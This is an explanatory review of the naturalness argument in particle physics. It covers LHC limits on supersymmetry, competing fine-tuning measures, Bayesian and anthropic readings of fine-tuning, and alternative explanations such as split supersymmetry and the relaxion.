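In fuller theories, some lighter superpartners have not been ruled out. Constantin and colleagues discuss a version of the simplest supersymmetric theory with 19 adjustable inputs. The second run's searches fail to exclude some combinations of inputs with gluinos as light as 1 TeV, or a top superpartner as light as 400 GeV, because the superpartners decay in many ways and no single search captures enough of the events. Constantin and colleagues combined up to 33 ATLAS and CMS analyses to recover some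 of the lost sensitivity to charginos and neutralinos, but could still firmly exclude only a small region.

The fraction of supersymmetric theories that the LHC has excluded depends on how the theories are weighted, just as the original argument did. A different way of sampling the inputs would give a different fraction. Few of the combinations that Constantin and colleagues sampled have light Higgsinos, for example, because their sample covers a vast range of masses. They warn against giving the surviving fraction of their sample a statistical meaning.

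### How much fine-tuning the limits imply

The older fine-tuning scores grow with the square of the superpartner masses. Baer and colleagues list the masses at which these scores reach about 30, or 3 percent tuning. For gluinos that mass is 600 GeV, so a gluino at 2.4 TeV, four times heavier, would have a score about 16 times as high, or about 480.

The next table applies the same scaling to other superpartners and gives the mass limits under a newer measure, which Baer and colleagues prefer.

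| Particle | Limit for an older score of 30 | Older score at the LHC exclusion | Limit for an electroweak score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluino | 600 GeV | 400–480 | 6 TeV |
| Lighter top superpartner | 450 GeV | 210–250 | 3 TeV |
| Superpartners of the lighter quarks | 500 GeV | 690 | 40 TeV |
| Higgsinos | 350 GeV | – | 350 GeV |

These are rough estimates, and the figure for the lighter quarks' superpartners matters only in theories that give all squarks similar masses at high energy. Scores of 200 to 500 mean tuning of 0.5 to 0.2 percent. They are far above the original limit of 10 but within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Feng's colleagues said they would tolerate. The Standard Model's apparent tuning is far more severe, at about 1 part in 10<sup>32</sup> if the model holds up to the Planck scale. Supersymmetry at these masses would therefore still remove nearly all of the original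 problem, but it would leave a smaller one that naturalness was supposed to rule out.

### The electroweak measure

Baer and colleagues argue that the older measures can exaggerate fine-tuning by a factor of up to 1,000. Their alternative uses only quantities at the energy scale of the weak force. It starts from the earlier equation for the Z boson's mass, halved and with a separate term, Σ, for the remaining quantum corrections:

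m<sub>Z</sub>²/2 = −m<sub>H</sub>² − Σ − M².

As before, m<sub>H</sub>² is the mass term of the Higgs field that interacts with the top quark, here taken at low energy. M is roughly the Higgsinos' mass, and Σ includes the corrections from the top superpartners. The left-hand side is about (64.5 GeV)².

The electroweak score is the size of the largest term on the right side of the equation, divided by m<sub>Z</sub>²/2. Each of the more than 40 corrections in Σ counts as a separate term. For Higgsinos of 350 GeV, the last term gives 350²/64.5², or about 29, so a score of 30 limits them to about 350 GeV. Top superpartners can be much heavier because they contribute only through quantum corrections. Gluinos affect the equation even less directly, so their limit is higher still.

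The two approaches differ most in how they treat physics at very high energy. Suppose m<sub>H</sub>² starts at (3 TeV)² at an energy of 10<sup>16</sup> GeV, and the effects of superpartners reduce it to −(100 GeV)² at low energy. Counting the starting value and the reduction separately gives two contributions that nearly cancel, each about 2,200 times m<sub>Z</sub>²/2 in size. The electroweak measure uses only the low-energy value, which gives a score of 2.4.

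Baer and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the two contributions are not independent, because the size of the reduction depends on the starting value. They also repeat their argument that a theory of supersymmetry breaking should link the superpartner masses. In one model from string theory, where a single mass determines the others, the older measure and the electroweak one give the same score.

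This is a good objection to treating every input as an independent draw. But nobody knows whether the true theory contains the required links, and the electroweak measure in effect assumes that it does, which favours supersymmetry. In the models Baer and colleagues favour, physicists can freely choose the starting value of m<sub>H</sub>², and they choose one that becomes small at low energy. Baer and colleagues describe their measure as the most conservative because it always gives a lower score than the others. A high electroweak score is therefore strong evidence of fine-tuning, but a low one doesn't rule out tuning at higher energies.

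Even this lenient measure counts against some theories. In the most widely studied version of supersymmetry, all the spinless superpartners and the Higgs fields start with the same mass at high energy. Baer and colleagues conclude from a typical set of these models that the LHC's gluino limit excludes the natural ones. When they add two adjustable inputs that let the Higgs fields start with different masses, they find many natural models that also give a Higgs boson near 125 GeV.

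### Why light Higgsinos could have escaped

The electroweak measure makes one fairly sharp prediction, that Higgsinos weigh less than about 350 GeV. LEP2's searches narrowed the range to roughly 100 to 350 GeV. The LHC has easily enough energy to produce such particles and may have done so many times.

Higgsinos are hard to recognise. There are two neutral ones and a charged pair, and in natural models their masses typically differ by only 5 to 20 GeV. When a heavier one decays to the lightest, the lightest carries away most of the energy and leaves the detector unseen. The visible particles have so little energy that the detector may not record the event.

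Physicists therefore look for collisions in which a quark or gluon also flies off with high energy. This gives the detector a clear signal to record, and the recoil boosts the other particles. Within these collisions, physicists search for a low-energy pair of electrons or muons with opposite charges. If the pair came from a Higgsino decay, its combined mass cannot exceed the mass difference between the two neutral Higgsinos, which helps distinguish these decays from ordinary processes.

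ATLAS and CMS have both recorded slightly more of these events than expected. Each excess is about two sigma, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20. With so many searches at the LHC, physicists should expect some excesses of this size, but one that appears in both experiments in the same kind of search is more interesting. Constantin and colleagues report, however, that Higgsinos are not the best explanation, because in some analyses a mixture of other superpartners fits the excesses better. They expect data from the collider's third run to settle the question.

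Dark matter experiments test natural supersymmetry separately. If the lightest Higgsino is stable, some should remain from the early universe and occasionally strike atomic nuclei in underground detectors. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors now appear to rule out natural Higgsinos if the early universe produced them in the standard way. They avoid this conclusion by proposing that other processes changed the number of Higgsinos, or that the Higgsinos decayed long ago and dark matter consists of axions. These proposals are possible, but the defence of natural supersymmetry now needs such further assumptions.

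### Moving the threshold

Dardashti and colleagues observe that physicists have repeatedly raised the amount of fine-tuning they will accept. Barbieri and Giudice set the limit at a fine-tuning score of 10 in 1988, and by the 2020s James Wells was prepared to accept scores approaching a million. Dardashti and colleagues also report that some physicists now use the scores only to compare theories, without rejecting any theory for scoring too high.

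The figure of a million comes from Wells (2021), in *Evaluation and Utility of Wilsonian Naturalness*. Wells accepts scores up to about 100, is suspicious of scores between 1,000 and 100,000, and calls a theory unnatural only at a million or more. He suggests finding the threshold by starting at 10<sup>13</sup>, a score he thinks no successful theory will ever have without some principle to explain it, and lowering the figure until one becomes nervous about ruling theories out. Other physicists have defended limits from 1,000 to a million.

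Wells wanted a threshold for calling a theory hopelessly improbable, which should be higher than one for calling it unattractive, so he was not simply relaxing Barbieri and Giudice's rule to save a theory. He compared a theory's constants just above the mass of each heavy particle with those just below it, and insisted on fixing the procedure in advance. In his two-number model, 18 percent of the pairs score above 10, so a theory that fails the 1988 limit of 10 is not especially unlucky, but only two in a million pairs score above a million.

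With the higher threshold, the LHC can no longer test the prediction. Raising the accepted score from 10 to a million multiplies the mass limits by about 300. A limit of 400 GeV rises to more than 100 TeV, while the LHC's total collision energy is below 14 TeV. The absence of superpartners does not refute someone who always accepted the higher threshold, but that person also had no reason to expect the LHC to find them.

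Peskin writes that many theorists are now "trying to explain that they never actually predicted" new particles at the LHC, or that they had given reasons why earlier experiments already excluded such particles. He himself was optimistic before the collider started, still finds the models compelling and thinks physicists "ought to own the reasoning" behind them. The earlier predictions and published mass limits largely support him, though some theorists expressed doubts in advance, including those who bet against supersymmetry in Copenhagen.

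The failed prediction does not show that supersymmetry is false. Constantin and colleagues answer no to the question in their paper's title, partly because superpartners could be too heavy for any feasible collider to produce. But if they are that heavy, supersymmetry no longer explains the Higgs mass, and that explanation was why the LHC had seemed the right place to look for them.

### The B-meson anomaly

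The most prominent current disagreement with the Standard Model concerns B mesons, particles that contain a bottom quark or its antiquark. About one in a million decays through a process called a penguin decay. Undiscovered particles could affect this process through quantum fluctuations, even if they are too heavy for the LHC to produce directly.

*‘Very, very exciting!’* (Torbet, 2026) reported in October that researchers who analysed 650 billion B-meson decays at the LHC found fewer penguin decays than the Standard Model predicts. The directions of the outgoing particles were also unexpected. CMS, with a different detector and method, found results that point the same way.

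The discrepancy is still below five sigma, the usual standard for a discovery. At five sigma, chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least that large only about once in 1.7 million times. More data can reduce the statistical uncertainty, but part of the discrepancy may come from the prediction. Processes involving charm quarks, known as "charming penguins", also contribute to these decays, and the size of their contribution is hard to calculate.

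If the anomaly is real, it would be evidence of physics beyond the Standard Model, and the general expectation that the LHC would find such physics was right. Vindicating the naturalness argument would also require evidence that the new particles limit the corrections to the Higgs mass.

### What the upgraded collider can test

The upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in 2030. CERN expects it to produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the LHC's original design. Physicists usually assume a final total of about 3,000 inverse femtobarns of data, more than five times what the LHC has delivered. The collision energy will be 14 TeV, almost the same as now, so the upgrade will help more with rare or hard-to-recognise events than with very heavy particles.

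Baer and colleagues review which superpartner masses the upgraded collider could probe in natural supersymmetric models. It could discover top superpartners up to about 1.7 TeV, or exclude them up to about 2 TeV. For winos, it could reach 1.1 TeV for discovery and 1.4 TeV for exclusion. It could discover gluinos up to about 2.8 TeV, only slightly above the present limit. All of these masses are below the electroweak measure's limits, which are 3 TeV for top superpartners and 6 TeV for gluinos. So if the searches find nothing, defenders of that measure could still say that natural superpartners are just out of reach.

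The search for Higgsinos could be more informative because their limit of 350 GeV is much lower. Baer and colleagues expect the upgraded collider to cover much of the relevant range of masses and mass differences, but to miss some cases above about 300 GeV. In one family of models, it should test every natural case. A confirmed Higgsino would revive the argument that superpartners keep the Higgs boson light, while a failure to find one would rule out most of the range that even the electroweak measure allows.

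## Can the constants of nature be given a probability distribution?

If gluinos and top superpartners are heavy enough to have escaped detection at the LHC, supersymmetric theories have fine-tuning scores of a few hundred. To read such a score as a probability, physicists must assign weights to the values the constants could have had, but they can measure the constants in only one universe. Critics conclude that the probabilities have no basis. Defenders reply that a probability can describe what physicists don't know, even if no random process set the constants.

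### One universe, one set of constants

In *Screams for Explanation*, Hossenfelder (2018) argues that most naturalness problems are ill-defined because nobody knows the probability distribution they depend on. Fine-tuning arguments work well when the distribution is known. For example, astronomers can say how unusual the solar system is because they have collected statistics on other planetary systems. But physicists can observe only one set of natural laws, so they cannot learn from data how the constants are distributed.

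Physicists who make naturalness arguments usually assume that the probability distribution for a constant is spread almost evenly between −1 and 1. Hossenfelder calls this circular, because assuming a width of about 1 makes numbers near 1 typical, while assuming a width of 10<sup>−14</sup> makes differences of 10<sup>−14</sup> typical. Objecting that a width of 10<sup>−14</sup> is itself fine-tuned requires a probability distribution over probability distributions, and so on without end. The usual defence of an even distribution is the principle of indifference, by which we treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. Arguments about the goals of AI systems also use this principle.

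Hossenfelder adds that a distribution is unnecessary. A theory needs only the actual value of a constant to make predictions, so by Occam's razor physicists should drop the distribution. Physicists adopt many other assumptions, such as the rule that vectors represent quantum states, simply because they work, and nobody asks how probable those are. Hossenfelder sees no reason to treat constants differently. One possible reason is that physicists can calculate what a theory would predict for other values of a constant, but have no comparable list of alternative rules.

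Anderson and Castaño conceded in *Measures of fine tuning* that choosing a distribution "necessarily introduces an element of arbitrariness". Anderson later told Williams that he and Castaño had imagined the fundamental constants as having "some smooth probability distribution". For some kinds of fine-tuning, whether the distribution is smooth matters much more than its exact shape.

### Small ratios and small differences

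The probability that a ratio is below 10<sup>−30</sup> depends on how we weight its possible values. If the weighting is even from 0 to 1, the probability is 10<sup>−30</sup>. A logarithmic weighting gives every factor of ten the same probability. If it runs from 10<sup>−40</sup> to 1, a quarter of the factors of ten lie below 10<sup>−30</sup>, so the probability is 25 percent. We know nothing about the ratio that would let us choose between these weightings, so Hossenfelder's objection is very strong here.

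Now suppose the small quantity is the difference between two independent numbers, which agree to within a small fraction ε of the larger one. If both numbers are positive and have the same smooth weighting f, the probability of this is about

P ≈ 2ε × ∫ x f(x)² dx.

The integral is 1/2 for the even weighting and about 1/92 for the logarithmic one.

| Weighting | One ratio below 10<sup>−30</sup> | Two numbers agreeing to 1 part in 10<sup>30</sup> |
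|---|---|---|
| Even, 0 to 1 | 10<sup>−30</sup> | 10<sup>−30</sup> |
| Logarithmic, 10<sup>−40</sup> to 1 | 25% | 2 × 10<sup>−32</sup> |
| Logarithmic, 10<sup>−60</sup> to 1 | 50% | 1.4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> |

The logarithmic weightings make a tiny ratio ordinary, but they make the close agreement even less likely. Shrinking the whole weighting towards zero doesn't help, because the two numbers get smaller but their relative difference doesn't. The agreement becomes likely only if f has an extremely narrow peak away from zero, or if the two numbers are not independent. Wells mentions two possible sources of a peak. The way constants change with energy can drive them towards particular values, and the many possible universes of string theory might favour some values over others.

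Hossenfelder's objection is weaker for the Higgs mass, which depends on the difference between two terms, at least if the Standard Model holds up to the Planck scale and those terms have to agree to 32 digits. But the superpartner mass limits predicted for the LHC depended on much milder cancellations. A fine-tuning score of a few hundred could be explained by a probability distribution with a peak less than one percent wide, or by a simple link between superpartner masses of the kind Baer and colleagues expect. The choice of distribution therefore matters much more for the LHC prediction than for the 32-digit problem.

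### Do the constants have to be random?

In his 2025 paper on the hierarchy problem, Wells argues that naturalness is useless unless the constants were drawn from some distribution. The draw might have happened through quantum fluctuations at the birth of our universe or, in his other example, through the Norse god Wotan throwing dice. If the constants could not have been otherwise, calling a light Higgs boson improbable would be a fallacy. The cosmological constant problem and the puzzle of why the universe contains more matter than antimatter would also disappear. Wells accepts the random draw because it seems intuitive, though he admits he cannot justify the intuition rigorously.

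In *It's all in your head*, Fowlie (2026) replies that ignorance is enough to justify assigning a probability. A computer program that prints either 0 or 1 might be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi or using a source of randomness. If we don't know how the program works, we are uncertain about the output in either case and can express that uncertainty as a probability. Fowlie says the probabilities in fine-tuning arguments are degrees of belief of this kind. They describe physicists' knowledge and are not part of the theory, so Occam's razor gives no reason to remove them.

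This is a good answer to Wells and to Hossenfelder's point about unnecessary structure. But it doesn't tell physicists which degrees of belief to have. We can check even odds for a digit of pi against the many digits already calculated, and we have no similar check for the constants of nature.

### How a tuned theory loses support

Fowlie's positive argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observation supports a theory more strongly the more probable the theory made it. A theory that allows many outcomes has to spread its probability over them, so each one gets less.

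Fowlie compares two laws for the height of a falling object. In the first, height depends on time and time squared. The second adds a term in time cubed with an adjustable coefficient, so it can fit any data at least as well. Four measurements still favour the simpler law by a factor of about 120, because the second law could also have fitted many results that did not occur. The factor depends on the prior, the weighting over the coefficient before seeing the data. Fowlie used a prior with a width of 50 m/s³. With a width far below 1 m/s³, the data hardly distinguish the two laws.

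Fowlie then compares two toy theories of the Z boson's mass, M<sub>Z</sub>, rounded to 100 GeV. Each has one unknown constant, μ:

- without a large correction, M<sub>Z</sub>² = μ²
- with a large correction, M<sub>Z</sub>² = Λ² − μ², where Λ is 10<sup>18</sup> GeV.

In the first theory, M<sub>Z</sub> is between 99 and 101 GeV if μ lies in a range about 2 percent wide. In the second, μ must lie in a range near 10<sup>18</sup> GeV whose width is 2 × 10<sup>−34</sup> of μ's value. If μ has the same logarithmic weighting in both theories, the observed mass favours the first by a factor of 10<sup>32</sup>.

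Fowlie looked for weightings that would remove this preference. One spreads μ over 10<sup>32</sup> times as many orders of magnitude in the first theory as in the second. Another favours large values of μ so strongly that both theories predict a Z boson mass near the Planck scale, which makes them equally bad. A third gives the second theory an extremely narrow peak at exactly the required value. None of these plausibly describes ignorance about μ.

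The calculation gives the change in the odds between two theories, so we must still decide how plausible each was beforehand. Hossenfelder had objected that Bayesian comparisons favour supersymmetry because they don't count the extra symmetry as an assumption that makes the theory less plausible. Fowlie accepts that someone could start out thinking theories without large corrections 10<sup>32</sup> times less plausible, but still finds it remarkable that one observation shifts the odds so much. It is hard to imagine being that sceptical, but ordinary doubts about supersymmetry could easily offset a factor of a few hundred.

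This type of calculation also yields the Barbieri–Giudice measure. In *Precise interpretations of traditional fine-tuning measures*, Fowlie and Herrera (2024) compare a complicated theory with an untuned one in which M<sub>Z</sub> simply equals a constant. They adjust one input φ of the complicated theory to give the measured mass and hold the others fixed. If φ has the same logarithmic weighting as the constant in the untuned theory, the factor by which the measured mass favours the untuned theory is exactly the Barbieri–Giudice score for φ, calculated for M<sub>Z</sub> instead of M<sub>Z</sub>², which halves the score. A similar measure had appeared in *Naturalness made easy* (2016) as a limiting case of a Bayesian comparison.

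If the two theories start out equally plausible and there are no others, a score of 100 leaves the complicated one with a probability of about 1 percent. That supports Giudice's reading of such a score as 1 percent tuning. Barbieri and Giudice's limit of 10 is also the threshold for strong evidence on one common scale for interpreting Bayesian comparisons.

The result still depends on which input physicists adjust. For one supersymmetric model, Fowlie and Herrera find a score of about 20 if they adjust the Higgsino mass parameter, but over 1,000 if they adjust the gluino's. The untuned theory is also only a toy, so even if a high score shows that such a theory would explain the Z boson's mass better, physicists may not be able to build a realistic one.

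### The proton's mass

The proton's mass is very sensitive to its inputs, yet physicists don't consider it fine-tuned. In a simplified formula from *A New Measure of Fine Tuning* (2007), it is

M<sub>p</sub> = C × exp(−K/g²),

where g is the strength of the strong force at the Planck scale, and C and K are constants. Anderson and Castaño put the score for g at 100 or more. At a score of 100, raising g by 1 percent would make the proton nearly three times as heavy.

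Anderson and Castaño point out that the proton's mass would have been very sensitive to g whatever that mass was. Dividing by the average sensitivity, as they proposed, therefore removes most of the score. If g is 0.5 and could have been anywhere from 0.25 to 1, their formulas reduce the proton's score from 100 to 2.7 with an even weighting and 1.8 with a logarithmic one. For a scalar particle such as the Higgs boson, however, the average sensitivity is about 1, so dividing by it leaves a score of roughly the squared cutoff divided by the particle's squared mass, which is still enormous.

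The correction needs a range to average over. *Focus Point Supersymmetry* agrees with the correction in principle but notes that choosing the range adds subjectivity. *A New Measure of Fine Tuning* points out that the corrected score also favours the largest possible value of the observed quantity. In the proton example, the score keeps falling as g and the proton's mass increase.

*Bayesian naturalness, simplicity, and testability applied to the B-L MSSM GUT* (2017) also finds, using a Bayesian calculation, that the proton's mass is not fine-tuned. The Barbieri–Giudice score assumes that the input and the mass it is compared with have equally wide ranges, which is a poor assumption here. If g varies by a factor of four, from 0.25 to 1, the proton's mass varies by about 81 orders of magnitude. A rival theory that takes the mass itself as the input, with a logarithmic weighting over those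 81 orders of magnitude, also gives the observed value little probability. Accounting for the two ranges reduces the factor of 100 against the strong-force explanation to about 0.7, so the observed mass no longer counts against it. The same adjustment would remove the fine-tuning of the Higgs mass only if the ranges differed by Fowlie's factor of 10<sup>32</sup>.

### Are the cancelling terms real?

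So far the argument has treated the bare mass term and the quantum correction as separate quantities that happen to cancel. Christof Wetterich argued that they need to cancel because of an inconvenient choice of parameters. Rosaler and Harlander develop this idea in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*.

The bare value depends on the cutoff. In the earlier example, counting only the top quark's contribution, it is 379 × (100 GeV)² if the cutoff is 10 TeV but about 0 if the cutoff is 0.51 TeV. Wilson's method adjusts all of a theory's parameters when the cutoff changes, so that its predictions stay exactly the same. A close cancellation can therefore appear in one description of a theory but not in an equivalent one.

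A crystal has a real cutoff, so one set of bare parameters describes the actual material. Rosaler and Harlander doubt that particle physics has such a set. They suggest identifying a theory with the whole family of equivalent descriptions, in which case no bare mass term ever had to be adjusted. They acknowledge that this approach does not yet rigorously define a quantum field theory. They also say that the failure to find new particles does not by itself show that the naturalness principle is wrong.

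The heavy-particle version of the hierarchy problem provides a reply, because changing the cutoff does not remove a cancellation between the effects of heavy particles. The simplest grand unified theories have a version of the problem even before quantum corrections, because they pair the Higgs field with a partner that has to be extremely heavy while the Higgs boson stays light. Wells therefore regards the heavy-particle problem as more physical than the cutoff problem. This reply is convincing if such particles exist, but nobody has observed any. Profumo cites a 2019 analysis in which Rosaler and Harlander conclude that much of the remaining tuning also depends on conventions.

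### What stays the same when the inputs change

Profumo thinks that some of what a fine-tuning score measures is objective, but agrees with Hossenfelder that the score depends on how physicists write a theory. His clearest example of this dependence is a model in which the amount of dark matter depends on a second particle with almost the same mass as the dark matter particle. The score is about 48 if the inputs are the two masses, but 1.3 if one input is instead the fractional difference between them, although the physics is identical.

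The general form of the relationship between inputs and observation is more stable. Profumo distinguishes three classes among models of dark matter:

- In power laws, the observed quantity grows as some power of the input, and scores are usually below 5.
- In single exponentials, scores are usually between 15 and 50.
- Steeper relationships, such as resonances, can have scores above 1,000.

Using another suitable set of inputs changes the score but not the class. But a better calculation can change the class, because it changes the relationship.

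Profumo has to exclude the mass difference as a suitable input. His reason is that its logarithm, which the score uses, becomes infinite as the difference goes to zero. But in the example the difference is small but not zero, and the two scores differ by a factor of about 37. The line between suitable and unsuitable inputs therefore seems less sharp than Profumo suggests.

A fine-tuning score is not a probability, even when everyone agrees on the score. If dark matter consists of axions, its abundance can depend on the angle at which the axion field started in the early universe. The abundance grows roughly as the square of that angle, so the score is about 2 whether the angle is 1 or 0.003. But if all starting angles are equally likely, the chance of one as small as 0.003 is only about 1 in 1,000.

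Physicists assign probabilities to the arrangements of molecules in a gas, even though they will never observe most of them. Profumo thinks this is justified because the laws of motion single out a weighting and physicists can test it on many similar samples. Neither is true of the constants, even in theories with many universes, where the weighting depends on how physicists handle the infinities. Profumo therefore takes a high score to mean that the observed value determines an input very precisely. He rejects the further inference that the universe is contrived.

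He directs his criticism mainly at cosmology, and he accepts the argument from the autonomy of scales when applied to the Higgs boson. That argument doesn't require a distribution over constants, but it also provides no measure of how improbable an exception would be.

### Naturalness without a distribution

The 4gravitons post also defends naturalness without probabilities. It assumes that the final theory of physics will have no adjustable dimensionless constants. The Higgs mass would then follow from that theory and could have no other value. Physicists know some theories of roughly this kind, though none that describes the real world, and they know of no way to get a light Higgs boson from one without new particles near the LHC's energies. On this view, the problem is that no suitable theory seems possible, so arguments about distributions are irrelevant.

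The post admits that this is partly an argument from ignorance, since physicists may not have found the right theory. Jacques Distler, who had lost his bet on new physics at the LHC, objected further in the comments that the same reasoning would require new physics just above the energy of the cosmological constant, where there is none. He still thought there ought to be new physics not far above the energy scale of the weak force, but saw no reason to believe there must be.

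## What could explain the missing particles?

The main explanations for why the LHC found no new particles near 1 TeV differ on which part of the naturalness prediction was wrong. Like any prediction based on what is generic, it relied on a space of possibilities, a way of weighting them, a feature that most of them share, and a reason to treat the actual case as a random draw.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What would support it |
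|---|---|---|
| The new particles are heavier or harder to detect | The feature: natural theories need not contain particles that the LHC would notice | Partners of the top quark, or unusual decays of the Higgs boson |
| Observers can exist only if the Higgs mass is small | The draw: we can only find ourselves where there are atoms | Indirectly, a long-lived gluino |
| A process in the early universe set the Higgs mass | The draw: the process favoured small values | A light particle that mixes with the Higgs boson, or certain gravitational waves |
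| High-energy and low-energy physics are linked | The space: many of the supposed possibilities cannot occur | A theory of quantum gravity that yields the observed Higgs mass |
| There was never a problem | The weighting: it had no basis | Continued absence of new particles, though most of the other explanations allow that too |

### Heavier or less visible particles

New particles may limit the corrections to the Higgs mass but be of a kind that the LHC could not produce or recognise. Light Higgsinos are one possibility. Peskin describes models in which the new particles are heavier than the usual estimates without requiring a very close cancellation.

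In one model, which Peskin developed with a colleague, the top quark makes μ² more negative while an additional heavy fermion makes it more positive. Because these effects offset each other, the other new particles could be too heavy for the LHC to produce with only modest tuning. The additional fermion might also account for dark matter.

Another model has a composite Higgs boson whose mass two separate chiral symmetries forbid. The Higgs boson gets a mass only if weak interactions break both symmetries, which gives

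μ² = −(3α<sub>w</sub>y²/8π²) × f²,

where f is the energy scale of the underlying symmetry breaking. The factor α<sub>w</sub>, about 1/30, was absent from the original top-quark correction. With y equal to 1, the observed μ² implies an f of about 2.8 TeV, where the original correction gave 0.51 TeV. A logarithm often enlarges the result, however, and brings f back down to about 1.4 TeV. The model also needs a partner of the top quark below the scale of the main symmetry breaking, so further LHC searches could still test it.

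Theories of "neutral naturalness" instead make the top quark's partners hard to produce. Proton collisions create heavy particles mainly through the strong force, which doesn't act on these partners. The best-known example, the Twin Higgs model of 2005, adds a hidden copy of the Standard Model whose own top quark cancels the correction. The Higgs boson would then interact slightly more weakly than the Standard Model predicts and sometimes decay into hidden particles. Precise measurements of the Higgs boson could reveal both effects.

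Peskin hopes for a collider in which quarks and gluons collide at about 10 TeV, roughly what a 100 TeV proton collider would provide. The collider would cost around $10 billion. He acknowledges that nobody can guarantee a discovery, because the Standard Model can remain valid up to the Planck scale, and that physicists still need a quantitative argument for why 10 TeV matters. Without one, physicists could defend this explanation after any null result by placing the particles at higher energies.

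### Selection by the existence of atoms

The Higgs mass may vary from one universe to another, and observers may exist only where it is small. This argument resembles Weinberg's about the cosmological constant, but it relies on the conditions for atoms rather than galaxies. Agrawal, Barr and colleagues worked out what would happen to atoms if the Higgs field had a different value in empty space in *The anthropic principle and the mass scale of the Standard Model*.

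Let x be that value divided by the one in our universe. Quark and electron masses are proportional to x. The neutron is heavier than the proton mainly because the down quark is heavier than the up quark, so a larger x makes neutrons more prone to decay. By their estimate, the decay of a free neutron releases

(2.5x − 1.7) MeV.

The decay of a free neutron releases 0.8 MeV in our universe. Neutrons inside a nucleus usually survive because the nucleus binds each particle with about 8 MeV. If the Higgs field's value were 5 times what it is, the decay would release about 11 MeV, so neutrons would decay even inside nuclei and hydrogen would be the only element. Above roughly 1,000 times the actual value, the stable particle would be made of three up quarks, and the only atoms would behave chemically like helium.

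The limit may be tighter, because stars build heavier elements starting from deuterium, whose nucleus has one proton and one neutron. Agrawal and colleagues tried two nuclear models, and this nucleus becomes unstable at x = 1.2 in one and x = 1.4 in the other. They did not treat that as a firm limit, because heavier nuclei might form another way after stars collapse. In *The Triple-Alpha Process and the Anthropically Allowed Values of the Weak Scale*, Jeltema and Sher added a lower limit of 0.90, below which stars would make little carbon.

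The argument also explains why the energy scales of the weak and strong forces are so close together, which supersymmetry does not. But Agrawal and colleagues varied only μ². If the strengths with which quarks and electrons interact with the Higgs field can vary too, a much larger Higgs field with much weaker interactions would give the same masses. In *Likely values of the Higgs vev* (2009), Donoghue, Dutta and colleagues let these strengths vary, with a weighting suggested by the observed particle masses. They still found that Higgs field values near ours were likely, although other assumptions could change the result.

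Agrawal and colleagues also left open whether observers could exist in some universes with a positive μ². If they could, a typical observer might not measure a negative μ² of about the size we do. As with the cosmological constant, the explanation requires an ensemble of universes that nobody has observed.

### Split Supersymmetry

Dimopoulos liked the argument from atoms but could not believe that the unification of the forces in supersymmetric theories was an accident. Split Supersymmetry keeps unification but gives up naturalness. In *Supersymmetric Unification Without Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Arkani-Hamed and Dimopoulos pointed out that the usual supersymmetric theories were already fine-tuned, because even with superpartners near 1 TeV, the cosmological constant had to be some 60 orders of magnitude smaller than expected. Given such severe tuning, they saw little reason to insist that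 the Higgs mass was not tuned too.

They illustrated this with two imaginary groups of universes from string theory:

- In one group, superpartners are near 1 TeV and the Higgs mass needs no tuning, but there are only 10<sup>40</sup> universes.
- In the other, superpartners are near 10<sup>10</sup> GeV and only about one universe in 10<sup>15</sup> has a light Higgs boson, but there are 10<sup>200</sup> universes.

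If a small enough cosmological constant occurs in only one universe in 10<sup>60</sup>, the first group probably contains no universe with galaxies. The second group is large enough to include universes with both a small enough cosmological constant and a fine-tuned Higgs mass. Almost all observers would then live in universes where the Higgs mass is fine-tuned. The numbers are invented, and Arkani-Hamed and Dimopoulos said that nobody understood string theory well enough to know which group is larger. Still, the example shows that a theory without fine-tuning need not be typical.

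In Split Supersymmetry the spinless superpartners, such as squarks, are extremely heavy, while those that are fermions can stay light because chiral symmetries protect their masses. Dimopoulos explains that the heavy masses barely affect unification, the meeting of the three forces' strengths, because squarks and the superpartners of leptons shift all three strengths in nearly the same way. Making squarks very heavy also removes several older problems with supersymmetry, such as unwanted transitions between types of quark.

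The theory makes the distinctive prediction that gluinos live unusually long if squarks are very heavy, because gluinos can decay only through squarks. A gluino could then travel a measurable distance before decaying, or cross the detector as a slow particle whose electric charge changes on the way. Its lifetime would indicate how heavy the squarks are. Arkani-Hamed and Dimopoulos also predicted a Higgs mass between roughly 120 and 150 GeV. The observed mass of 125 GeV is in this range, but this is only mild support because the Standard Model without superpartners also allows it.

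The LHC has not found such a gluino, but Giudice and Romanino had warned in *Split Supersymmetry* that neither unification nor dark matter guarantees particles within its reach. Dimopoulos still considers split supersymmetry the most likely theory, though he says the colliders best suited to test it may be half a century away. He also accepts that finding it would strengthen the case for selection without proving that other universes exist.

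### The relaxion and other early-universe processes

The Higgs mass could also be small because it changed during the early universe and stopped at a small value. The best-known proposal is the relaxion, a field φ similar to the axion. As *WISPedia* (2026), an encyclopedia of light and weakly interacting particles, describes it, the Higgs mass term depends on this field roughly as

μ² ≈ Λ² − gφ,

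where g is a very small constant. The process has these steps:

1. At first μ² is large and positive, so the Higgs field is zero in empty space.
2. The relaxion rolls slowly down a gentle slope in its energy, which reduces μ². The expansion of the universe acts as friction.
3. When μ² becomes negative, the Higgs field becomes nonzero.
4. The nonzero Higgs field creates bumps on the slope, and these stop the relaxion soon afterwards.

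The Higgs mass ends up far below Λ for nearly every starting value of the relaxion. The mistaken part of the naturalness prediction is therefore its assumption of a random draw.

Physicists could look for the relaxion directly, because it mixes with the Higgs boson and so interacts weakly with ordinary matter. The experimental limits depend on its mass and interactions, and on whether anything besides the expansion of the universe slowed it down. The simplest version, in which the relaxion is also the axion, has already failed because the relaxion stops where the strong-force angle θ is far too large. Theorists have had to extend the model as a result.

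*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) criticises the relaxion as ad hoc, because theorists introduced it to solve one problem and no observation supports it. The article adds that the model does not even meet 't Hooft's criterion, because it breaks a gauge symmetry, a kind of symmetry that should be exact. The relaxion also replaces one small number with another, since the slope must be extremely gentle.

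Other proposals rely on different events in the early universe. In N-naturalness, many copies of the Standard Model exist, differing only in their Higgs mass terms. After the universe's early rapid expansion, a decaying field puts most of its energy into one copy, which becomes the world we see. The original model favours the copy with the lightest Higgs boson of the right kind. In a variant from *i-incidental N-naturalness* (2025), the field mainly heats a copy whose Higgs boson has nearly the same mass as the field. An abrupt transition in one of the copies could then have produced gravitational waves, whose strength would depend on how much energy that copy received.

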